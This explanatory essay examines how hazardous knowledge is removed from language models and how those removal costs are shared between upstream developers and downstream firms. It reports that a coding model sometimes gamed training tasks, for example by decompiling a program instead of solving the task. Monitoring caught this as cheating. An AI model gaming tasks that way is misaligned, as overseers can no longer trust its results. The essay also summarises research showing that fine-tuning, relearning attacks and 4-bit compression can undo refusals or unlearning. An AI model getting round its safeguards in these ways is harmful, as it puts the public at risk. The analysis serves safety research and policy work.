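Compression can undo unlearning even though, unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Firms routinely compress models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter and makes the model cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of 4-bit compression on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the unlearning methods that also tried to preserve usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after it.

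The cause is rounding. A simple form of compression rounds every weight in a block to a multiple of a fixed step:

step = largest weight in the block ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to a model's weights, because large ones damage the rest of the model. Compression can cancel these small changes by rounding the weights. Suppose the largest weight is 0.08, so 4-bit compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318, both values round to 0.03 and the change is lost. With 8 bits the step is only 0.000625, so the two values round differently and the change survives.

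Zhang and colleagues ran their test on books and news. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, extended it to hazardous knowledge and found that the changes existing methods made were typically 47 to 828 times smaller than the 4-bit rounding step. They conclude that these methods either lose their effect under compression or barely change the model. In one of their worst cases, unlearning cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 53.7% to 27.0%, close to guessing, but compression raised it back to 40.3%.

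The results are more mixed than that conclusion implies. On a Llama model of similar size, an existing method called NPO cut the hazardous biology score from 76.3% to 44.3%, and compression lowered it slightly further, to 42.3%. The model's general score fell only from 60.3% to 56.3%. Sadhu and colleagues' own method did only slightly better, ending at 39.0% on hazardous biology and 57.3% on general knowledge. But NPO did worse on the Qwen model, where it lowered the general knowledge score by 25 points and the hazardous score rose by 3.7 points after compression.

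Sadhu and colleagues' method changes only about 3% of the parameters, chosen for their role in the hazardous answers, and makes each change at least as large as the rounding step. The removal survived compression in every test, but it was fairly modest in the Qwen model, whose hazardous biology score was 58.1% after compression, down from 80.3% originally.

Researchers' software may be part of the problem. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, examined seven public code collections for unlearning. When run on one chip, five of them by default store weights in a 16-bit format and round to the nearest available value after every training step. Most steps are too small to change the stored value, so 83–95% of the weights never change in the most widely used code. The changes that do occur are concentrated in weights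 close to zero, where 4-bit rounding easily erases them.

Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding rule, so that the software rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. After long runs, this cut the compressed model's score for reproducing news articles from 30.2 to 0.09. Those runs had removed too much, so runs stopped earlier give a fairer comparison. In those, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 points with random rounding.

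Other repairs look promising. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) puts all the changes into a small set of added weights, where they are large enough to survive compression. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that largely kept its effect on hazardous knowledge at both 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general usefulness. Unlearning can therefore survive compression, but whether it does depends on the method, the model, the rounding inside the training software and the particular 4-bit format. The developer controls most of these, but a customer who downloads the weights usually picks the format.

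### The missing reference model

The natural standard for deleting particular documents is to match a model retrained without them. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that "local" unlearning methods cannot in general meet this standard. These methods are the most efficient because they use only the forget set, the data to be deleted.

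The difficulty is that developers train models in stages, and the order of the stages matters. Yu and colleagues consider two simple linear models that learned from the same two datasets in opposite orders. Both then unlearn the same forget set by the same local method. If d is the average squared difference between their predictions after t steps, then once t is large enough

d ≥ C(1 + r)^(2t)

where C and r are positive numbers that depend on the data. The gap grows exponentially, so the two models cannot both stay close to a single retrained model. A local method has no information about which order it is dealing with, so it can't correct for it.

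The proof covers only linear models, but Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence, varying the position of the dataset to be forgotten, and then ran identical unlearning. In the larger models, the effect on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the model had just learned the material.

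A downstream firm seldom knows the order in which the developer trained the model, and any fine-tuning the firm does adds another stage. The result doesn't apply to methods that use a retain set, including CUT, or to developers who prepare for deletion during training. Those methods may do better, but they need more data, and nobody has shown that they match retraining for large language models.

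Even a very low score is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives an example using memorised news articles. After 4-bit compression, a model retrained without the articles still scored 20.1 for reproducing their text, presumably because some of the wording is easy to guess. The unlearned model scored 5.8, so unlearning had suppressed the text rather than brought the model closer to a retrained one.

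### The price of a run and the price of a test

The WMDP team tried between 10 and 1,000 training batches for CUT. Take the largest number, and assume that each batch contains eight passages of 512 tokens. That makes about 4.1 million tokens. Allow 8 operations per parameter per token, which covers ordinary training plus a pass through the frozen copy and is generous, since CUT updates only three layers. For Yi-34B, the total is

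8 × 34 billion parameters × 4.1 million tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about 0.004% of the computing EleutherAI needed to train a model a fifth of the size. Even at a tenth of the arithmetic speed EleutherAI reached, the run would take five or six hours on one H100 chip and cost about $13. A hundred trial runs to find good settings would cost $1,300.

Testing costs more than removal. The automated attack on the unlearned Yi-34B ran for over seven hours on an A100, an older chip, to test a single question. The whole removal took about as long. At that rate, a hundred questions would take over 700 hours. The attack failed, but the fine-tuning described above later succeeded, so a developer can't rely on one kind of test. Lee and colleagues used seven kinds of relearning attack on their WMDP models and averaged the results over four repetitions, which implies 28 training runs for each model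 and subject. Somebody should then repeat the main tests in each compressed format that customers are likely to use.

As with filtering, computing costs less than labor. Experts have to write the questions, and people have to design the attacks and judge the answers. Some of this work can be reused for many models, but the attacks need repeating whenever the model changes.

### What a customer cannot check

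A downstream firm with the weights can run the public WMDP questions, measure the model's general knowledge and test the model in the compressed format the firm uses. It can also check whether fine-tuning the model raises its scores on hazardous knowledge again. A firm without the weights can do only some of these checks.

But a customer cannot search the training data for other documents that taught the same material, and it cannot compare the model with a retrained version unless the developer has made one. It may also lack the most relevant test questions. The WMDP team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them privately to confirm that unlearning had worked on more dangerous material. Developers have good reasons to keep such tests secret, but a customer then has to trust the result.

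This makes it awkward to require unlearning of either side. A rule requiring downstream firms to apply unlearning would cost those with the weights very little, and most could comply without making the model much safer. A rule requiring proof that the knowledge is gone would suit the upstream developer better, because the developer has the data, the training history and the private tests. But the developer's certificate would describe the model as released. A customer who compresses it to save memory, or fine-tunes it on harmless records, may restore the knowledge without meaning to or noticing. Someone has to test the changed model again, so in practice either the developer must run its private tests on customers' versions or customers must get access to those tests through a trusted evaluator.

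## How downstream firms adapt models

Compressing or fine-tuning a model can bring back knowledge that its developer tried to remove, but many downstream firms never change a model's parameters. Some only write instructions for a model that runs on its developer's computers. A few train a downloaded model for longer than the original developer did. A firm's options for dealing with hazardous knowledge depend mostly on where it falls between these extremes.

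### Five forms of adaptation

The lightest form of adaptation is prompting. A firm sends text to the developer's interface, along with standing instructions such as a reply format, and receives text back. It can see the model's answers but not the parameters or training data. It can rewrite the instructions, limit what users may ask and add a filter. It can also test the model with dangerous questions, which shows whether the model refuses but not what it would reveal if it stopped refusing.

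The firm pays for each token and for the staff who write the prompts. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Teams using the most powerful models considered the running cost negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers who would otherwise do the work. Upgrades caused more trouble. A new model could break a product that relied on the old one's behavior, so one team ran both. Safety test results likewise apply only to the version that the firm tested.

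A firm can also connect the model to documents or tools. Software might search a hospital's treatment guidelines and paste the relevant passages into the prompt, or the model might run code and browse the web. Nine of the 20 teams had built elaborate systems of this kind. These connections let the product do more without changing the model's parameters, and they can supply facts that a filtered model lacks. The firm chooses every connection, so it can leave out hazardous papers, log searches and restrict tools. One team let its agent read production systems but not alter them, and another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. The firm pays extra to prepare the documents, maintain the software and run longer prompts.

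When a firm fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it uploads examples and the developer's machines adjust the parameters. The firm can then use its own version of the model but usually can't download it. It can compare the old and new versions' answers but can't inspect the parameters of either. The developer sees the examples, so it can screen them and test the resulting model. The training run is often a small part of what fine-tuning costs the firm. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed complained about the effort of fine-tuning and about having to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

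A firm that downloads the weights can inspect and change every parameter. It can fine-tune all of them, or freeze them and train a small set of added parameters called an adapter, which takes less memory. It can also run unlearning, compress the model and try to break its safeguards. It usually can't read the original training data. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were of models with available training data. By 2025, that share had fallen to 39% (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

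Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, but a large model is expensive even to hold in memory. EleutherAI's 300-million-token fine-tuning attacks on its own models cost at most about $400 each, and a harmless run of that length would cost the same. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, which fill about 520 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Holding them takes seven 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which in practice means a machine with eight. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, that machine costs about $165,000 a year before any training.

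The most intensive form of adaptation is continued large-scale training. The firm trains the model on a large new body of text, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The firm controls all the new data and the scoring, and can test the model at every stage. However, it needs a research team and many chips, and it still can't see the data the original developer used to train the model.

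### How common each form is

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used models without any further training. Five fine-tuned on examples, three of them only for certain business clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen relied on closed models, so some of the six that used extra training probably got it through a host. Fine-tuning was more common among teams with strict limits on response time, three out of four of which did it.

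These proportions are rough. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network before widening the search, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study also covers only agents, and only from April to November 2025. Still, its explanation is convincing: prompting is quicker than fine-tuning and carries over better to a new model.

Data from public repositories show a different pattern because they leave out firms that only use models through an interface. Among the most popular models on Hugging Face up to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 21% of downloads to models made by fine-tuning another model on examples, 16% to continued pretraining and 4% to compression. Another 7% went to models that had been adapted two or more times. These figures include image and speech models, and they seem to count a developer's chat version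 of its own base model as an adaptation. "Continued pretraining" covers runs of any size, so the 16% doesn't mean that many firms train on a huge scale. Small adapters are the usual choice for recent text and image generators such as Llama 3, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

Much of this adaptation now starts from one company's models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that the share of new fine-tuned models and adapters based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. If developers kept building on Alibaba's next models, most new public adaptations would inherit any hazardous knowledge Alibaba left in, and any filtering it did on the pretraining data would carry over to them without their developers doing anything.

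Information about a model passes down less reliably than its parameters do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. An adapted model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models had documentation whose wording marked it as automatically generated.

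Licences also changed in about 15% of the parent-child pairs, usually towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. Yet when an adapted Gemma model carried a different licence, that licence was most often a permissive one with no such conditions. A firm at the end of the chain may therefore never see the first developer's warnings. Hopkins and colleagues write that, in supply chains in general, a firm typically knows its direct suppliers but not everyone further back.

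### Composer, a model with two makers

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose a base from three open-weight models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Cursor tested their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted its private code. Kimi came first on knowledge, with 83.2%, while DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. None of the criteria listed in the report concerns safety. If one of the three developers had paid to filter out weapons knowledge, this apparently would not have made Cursor more likely to choose its model.

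Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close imitation of its own product, rewarding correct and concise work. On Cursor's test of real engineering problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the scores were 47.3% and 61.7%.

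Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched the model. VentureBeat reported that within hours an outside developer found Kimi's name in the product's network traffic. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed that Kimi was the base model and said it accounted for roughly a quarter of the total computing. Moonshot was pleased and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Before the developer's discovery, a customer worried about hazardous knowledge would not have known which company had chosen most of the general training data.

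Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing as the base model had taken, or nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold for treating a modifier as a provider. For Composer 2.5, Cursor went back to the same version of Kimi K2.5 and trained it on 25 times as many artificially generated tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The company's product page, Cursor's *Composer*, puts the share of computing that went into this additional training at 85%. The ratios are

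Composer 2: 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 times the base model's computing

Composer 2.5: 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7 times the base model's computing

On these numbers, Cursor's own training nearly doubled between the two versions. Cursor reported both shares but has not published the totals behind them, so the comparison is approximate.

A company's share of the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to whether it supplied the model's hazardous knowledge. Cursor used its three quarters of the computing for Composer almost entirely to train on code. Any knowledge of dangerous viruses in Composer therefore probably comes from Moonshot's pretraining data, and would even if Cursor's share rose to 99%.

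Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 improved skills closely related to hacking. During training, the model sometimes got around a task instead of solving it. In one case it decompiled a Java program (turned machine code back into readable code) to reconstruct an interface. In another it worked out the format of a leftover file to recover a deleted function's signature. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and treated them as cheating, but a person looking for weaknesses in someone else's software needs much the same skills. If Cursor had started from a model whose developer had filtered out hacking material, this kind of training might have restored some of the lost ability.

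The technical report contains no tests of Composer's hazardous knowledge or its refusals. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in an AI newsletter, lists the extra training data as undisclosed, so the public doesn't know exactly what Cursor added. Cursor could have run the public WMDP questions with little extra money or equipment, because it already tests versions of the model during training and can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers in a single cluster, with control over their internet access.

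Cursor may not remain a downstream developer for long. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the two had already begun training a much larger model from scratch. By November, the coding tool had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). A company that trains from scratch can filter its own pretraining data, which Cursor could not do with Kimi.

### A clinical-notes tool

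A ten-person firm that sells a tool for writing up doctors' visits might send each transcript to a developer's API and get back a draft note, whereas the app that Hopkins and colleagues describe uses a fine-tuned model. If a transcript is 4,000 tokens and the note is 700, each note costs about 2 cents at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is Cursor's price for the faster version of Composer 2.5. A hundred thousand visits would cost $2,250. Producing the WMDP questions and data cost roughly ninety times that, so this firm should not be expected to write its own tests for weapons knowledge.

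The downstream firm has no way to remove knowledge from the model. It could ask for a contractual promise that the developer had filtered the training data, but it couldn't check whether the promise was true. One team in Pan and colleagues' study relied on a similar agreement that its model provider would not train on medical records.

The firm can keep its product narrow by accepting only recordings of appointments, selling only to verified clinics, and rejecting any output that doesn't look like a medical note. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would have to get a clinic's account, read the question aloud in a fake appointment, and get an answer that passed the format check. These restrictions take little away from the product because doctors don't want anything else from it. Cursor can't restrict Composer nearly as tightly, since programmers pay for open-ended help.

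Most firms of either kind probably don't look for hazardous knowledge. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test questions even for their product's main task. They relied on comparing versions, monitoring the product and listening to users. Those methods can catch a badly written note, but ordinary users have no reason to ask about nerve agents, so their complaints won't reveal that the model can answer.

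### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

A firm that does train a model can damage its safeguards by accident. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) describes experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, using the company's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on common datasets of harmless instructions and answers weakened the model's refusals. The effect was larger with harmful data, and after training on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, the model complied with nearly any harmful request.

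A likely reason is that models learn to refuse late in training, from a fairly small amount of data. If a firm then trains a model on thousands of examples in which the right response is always to help, the model becomes less likely to refuse. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect, because a model rewarded for completing coding tasks gets no reward for declining one unless the firm includes some tasks that it ought to decline. Refusals also lower a model's score when firms compare products. In Cursor's tests of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks, and Cursor scored each as zero.

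The models of 2023 are long out of date, and hosts have had time to improve their screening, but the underlying weakness remained in 2025. In O'Brien and colleagues' Wikipedia test that year, protections added after pretraining wore off, while filtering survived. The protections that wore off were not a commercial model's refusals, so the result is only indirect evidence about today's products.

Losing refusals therefore matters less when a model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Suppose someone puts 1,000 dangerous questions to a model that can answer 80% of them correctly but refuses 98% of the time, whatever the question. It gives 16 useful answers. If careless fine-tuning cuts its refusal rate to 60%, it gives 320. With the same drop in refusals, a filtered model that can answer only 5% correctly would go from one useful answer to 20. It would then be about as safe as the unfiltered model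 was before fine-tuning.

The numbers are invented. They weight all answers equally, although some are more dangerous than others, and they exclude documents that an attacker might supply. But they show how an upstream filter can save downstream firms money. A firm that fine-tunes a well-filtered model has less reason to pay for new weapons tests after each change. It still needs to check that the model refuses to help with harms that take little special knowledge, such as harassment or fraud, and filtering protects much less against hacking.

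### Who can do what

The table lists the tasks by type of firm. A company can appear in more than one row. OpenAI, for example, is both an upstream developer and a host.

| Type of firm | Safety tasks it can carry out | Tasks only it can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Filtering, unlearning, refusal training, private testing | Leaving documents out of the original pretraining data, and searching that data for what a filter missed |
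| Host of a fine-tuning service | Screening customers' examples, testing or unlearning the tuned models, cutting off access | Spotting misuse across many customers' tuned models |
| Firm using prompts, documents or tools | Filtering inputs and outputs, verifying users, narrowing the product | Choosing which documents and tools the product can reach |
| Firm fine-tuning on a host's servers | The same, plus retesting refusals after each run | Keeping hazardous material out of the examples before it uploads them |
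| Firm fine-tuning downloaded weights | Unlearning, refusal training, attempts to restore removed knowledge | Testing the exact version it has compressed and put to use |
| Firm doing large-scale further training | All the tasks open to a firm with the weights, plus thorough tests throughout training | Filtering the data it adds, and rewarding refusals where they are right |

In the last column, a firm's position in the supply chain matters more than its size. Cursor used several times as much compute to train Composer as Moonshot had used to train the base model, Kimi, but it was no more able than the clinical-notes firm to remove a virology paper from Kimi's pretraining data. Moonshot could not have known which coding tasks Cursor would invent or what the model would learn from them.

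For firms in the middle column, resources matter a great deal. A rule requiring every downstream firm to test for hazardous knowledge would mean a few more test runs for Cursor. The clinical-notes firm could send the public WMDP questions through the interface, but it couldn't tell a model that lacks the knowledge from one in which the knowledge is well hidden. This firm would benefit most from a plain statement of what the developer filtered, how it tested the result and which version it tested, so that the firm could at least choose its supplier sensibly.

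## The argument that the cheapest cost avoider should pay

An upstream developer can keep hazardous documents out of pretraining for a small fraction of what the model costs, while downstream firms can't do it at all. The economic argument that the developer should therefore also pay comes from accident law, where the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost is called the cheapest cost avoider.

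### Calabresi and Coase

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the idea in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Lawyers had usually asked whether one person should compensate another for a particular injury. According to *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005), Calabresi asked what a society should do about accidents in general. His answer was to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Some accidents are therefore not worth preventing. If a precaution costs $100 and averts an expected loss of $60, society is $40 better off without it.

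Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, turned this argument into advice for a lawmaker who doesn't know all the costs. If nobody is sure that an activity is worth its costs, the lawmaker should charge whoever is best placed to weigh its benefits against its costs. For accidents and pollution, that suggests charging whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If the lawmaker can't tell who that is, they should charge whoever can most easily correct the mistake by getting the cheapest avoider to act. They must also judge whether a market or a direct order is likely to work better.

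The market might make the lawmaker's choice of who pays unimportant. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping the steer then means turning down $3, so the rancher makes the same choice. The law affects how much money each man has but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

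This result requires bargaining to cost nothing, which Coase considered very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they won't bargain, and the outcome will depend on how the law first assigned their rights.

Coase also argued that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, so a sensible rule has to compare the two losses. Filtering likewise protects the public from weapons but takes useful answers away from biologists, so anyone who considers only the danger will remove too much.

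### The upstream case, step by step

The argument for charging the upstream developer runs as follows:

1. The developer removes the knowledge once, whereas downstream firms would each have to remove it again.
2. The developer knows what is in the training data.
3. Removal works better before training than after it.
4. Therefore the developer should pay.

A developer needs to filter a model's training data only once, but the argument exaggerates how much work downstream firms would duplicate if they were responsible instead. They could use unlearning or programs that block dangerous answers, and a hundred firms can buy the same blocking program. A host can reuse one set of tests on all its customers' fine-tuned models, and a firm selling a narrow product, such as a clinical-notes tool, may need very little protection. Developers also have to repeat the filtering for each new model, and they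 release new models often.

Having the training data doesn't mean a developer understands it. EleutherAI needed outside experts' judgments to build its filter. When Anthropic wanted its program for blocking biology requests to block fewer harmless ones, it consulted experts inside and outside the company about where to draw the line, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer's advantage is that it can search the data and act on what it finds. It knows much less about what its customers' customers do with biology.

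O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests support the claim that early removal works better for biology. The evidence is much weaker for hacking, and a search tool can still supply what the filter removed.

It makes sense for developers to filter out dangerous biological knowledge. But the conclusion that they should pay follows only if removing it upstream is still cheaper after counting what legitimate users lose, and if whoever does the work should also bear its cost.

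### Adding up the total cost

Return to Firm A, which spends $2 million on filtering and testing and has 100 licensees. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let F be the cost of upstream removal, M the number of legitimate users who lose something by it, and v the average value each loses. If the licensees removed the knowledge themselves, each of N firms would spend c. Upstream removal is cheaper if

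F + Mv < Nc

Suppose that F is $2 million, M is 1,000, N is 100 and c is $50,000, most of it for testing. Downstream removal then costs $5 million in total. The cost of upstream removal depends on v.

| Value lost per user (v) | Upstream total (F + Mv) | Downstream total (Nc) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2.5 million | $5 million | Upstream |
| $2,000 | $4 million | $5 million | Upstream |
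| $3,000 | $5 million | $5 million | Equal |
| $10,000 | $12 million | $5 million | Downstream |

Above $3,000, the answer reverses, and it is cheaper for a hundred firms each to do the work than for one firm to do it for all of them.

A larger number of licensees helps the upstream case less than one might expect. Williams and colleagues' figure of 18,000 organisations using one Microsoft service makes removal by each of them look absurd. But new licensees bring new users. If every licensee has ten users who lose something, M is 10N, and upstream removal is cheaper only if

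v < c/10 − F/(10N)

With 100 licensees the limit is $3,000, as before. With 18,000 it is about $4,989, and it never reaches $5,000. Adding licensees spreads the cost of the filter over more firms but doesn't reduce each biologist's loss.

The calculation also treats the two methods as equally safe. If upstream removal left $4 million less expected harm, the turning point would rise from $3,000 to $7,000. Downstream removal also blocks legitimate questions, though a downstream firm can avoid blocking the subjects its customers need. So v should include only the extra loss from removing the knowledge for everyone.

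In Coase's world without bargaining costs, the firms would use the cheaper method whatever the law required. Suppose v is $500 and the law puts the duty on the licensees. Each licensee could pay A between $25,000 and $50,000 to filter, which would cover A's costs, compensate the users and still save the licensees money. If v were $10,000 and the duty fell on A, A could avoid a $12 million loss by paying the licensees $5 million to do the work, provided that A bore the users' losses through lower sales.

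In practice the first bargain would be hard to strike because each licensee would like the other 99 to pay, and none could check the filtering. The second is easier because A already has a contract with every licensee and can offer them all the same discount for adding safeguards. Calabresi and Melamed's advice about correcting mistakes therefore favours starting with the developer, at least when it hosts the model or licenses it directly. This may be a better argument for the upstream side than the claim that developers know their data, because it holds even if the lawmaker has guessed wrong about v.

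### When one failure is enough

Suppose each of the 100 licensees removes the knowledge successfully with probability 0.99, and that their successes are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

There is a 63% chance that at least one firm fails. For a 90% chance that all succeed, each firm would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time, which would be hard for a ten-person company.

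If A filters upstream and also succeeds with probability 0.99, there is a 1% chance of failure, but that failure would make all 100 products unsafe. The average number of unsafe products is therefore one whether filtering happens upstream or downstream. If harm is proportional to the number of unsafe products, the two arrangements are equally dangerous. But if an attacker needs only one unsafe product, downstream filtering is 63 times as likely to leave at least one.

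Hazardous knowledge is closer to the case where one weak product is enough, because an attacker can look for the weakest product and get the answer from it. But the attacker still has to find that product and get an account, which may be difficult if the seller deals only with verified hospitals. The licensees' failures are also unlikely to be independent. Firms that buy the same blocking program will tend to succeed or fail together, so their combined risk is closer to that of a single upstream filter.

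The same arithmetic weakens the case for filtering upstream. If ten developers make comparably capable models and each filters adequately with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An attacker who can choose among the models will choose an unfiltered one. In the earlier example, A's filter prevented $10 million of expected harm to outsiders. If 80% of that harm would move to a rival's unfiltered model, the filter prevents only $2 million, which equals its cost before counting any loss to biologists. At a v of $500, the filter is therefore no longer worth having.

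This doesn't help the case for charging downstream firms, because an attacker could get round their efforts in the same way. It does mean that an upstream rule has to cover every developer of a sufficiently capable model, and that a developer that is the only one to filter may impose real losses on its users for little public benefit. Getting ten developers to comply is still easier than getting 18,000 downstream firms to comply. How those developers and their customers would react is a separate problem.

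### What downstream firms know

Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on the party best placed to compare benefits with costs, and for many uses of biology that party is downstream of the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that users understand best how they will use a system, although they may not know of limitations further back in the chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* points out that specialist firms also hold confidential data that upstream developers can't get. A vaccine company knows which pathogen it is working on, who in the laboratory has permission to handle it, and what a month's delay would cost, while the developer sees only a question about growing a virus.

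People can have innocent reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens and toxins from a model could make it less useful for this kind of work. Removing knowledge of software flaws could likewise make it less useful to security firms.

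The value at stake may be large and seems to be growing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, a first step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked across 12 targets, compared with the usual 10–15%. A company that wanted ten working designs would have to test between 67 and 100 at the usual rate, but only about 20 at Mythos's rate. These results don't show how much of the ability would survive filtering, but they make a v well above $3,000 plausible for some users in the worked example.

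A company's own loss is also smaller than the loss to everyone else. If a better vaccine arrives a year late, the people who catch the disease in the meantime lose much more than the company does. The harm from a weapon falls mostly on people outside the company, and so does much of the harm from removing too much biological knowledge. The figure for v should include both the private and the public loss, though nobody can estimate the public loss with much confidence.

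Downstream firms are often the cheapest avoiders of another kind of risk because they control tools and access. The clinical-notes firm can restrict its product at almost no cost, whereas a developer would have to guess which of its customers could accept the same limits. The idea of a single cheapest avoider works best when either of two precautions would make the other unnecessary, as when only one of two drivers needs to swerve. Upstream filtering and downstream access controls are only partly substitutes, so a society may want both the developer to filter and the hospital to guard its passwords.

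The argument doesn't imply that downstream firms should bear most of the cost. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks they had no practical control over. A vaccine firm can judge the value of an answer about virology, but it usually can't find out what other knowledge the model contains.

### Selling the full model only to vetted users

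The average value of v in the worked example conceals something useful. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 users lose only $100 each, because they are students or curious members of the public, while ten vaccine and biosecurity firms lose $1 million each. The total loss is about $10.1 million, or slightly more than $10,000 per user, so downstream removal looks cheaper. But A could give everyone else the filtered model and offer an unfiltered one to the ten firms. If vetting, hosting and monitoring cost $100,000 per firm, the total would be

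$2 million + $99,000 + $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

This option costs $1.9 million less than downstream removal. It is the better choice as long as the unfiltered version adds less than $1.9 million of expected harm, for example through stolen accounts.

By the autumn of 2026, leading developers were doing something similar, although mostly with guards rather than removal. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a block that sent almost all biology requests to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August it narrowed the block, which cut diverted requests by about 85%. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable for their work, because it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. For these users, v was the difference in value between Fable's answer and Opus's, which is smaller than the value of having any model.

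Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while vetted life scientists and security teams can apply for Mythos. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. For security work, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, so a team can apply for the one that suits its work.

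OpenAI has a comparable system for biology. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements, after checks that cover biosafety and security. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. A separate tier gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, has its own application process.

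These programs answer much of the objection that safeguards deprive vaccine makers of useful tools, but they are expensive to run. Staff must read applications, inspect institutions' controls, watch for misuse and keep adjusting the blocking program. Developers pay for most of this at first. Applicants also bear some of the cost. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for details of their organisation and intended uses, and a laboratory without formal security controls may have to set some up. When a government helps choose participants, taxpayers pay for its officials' time.

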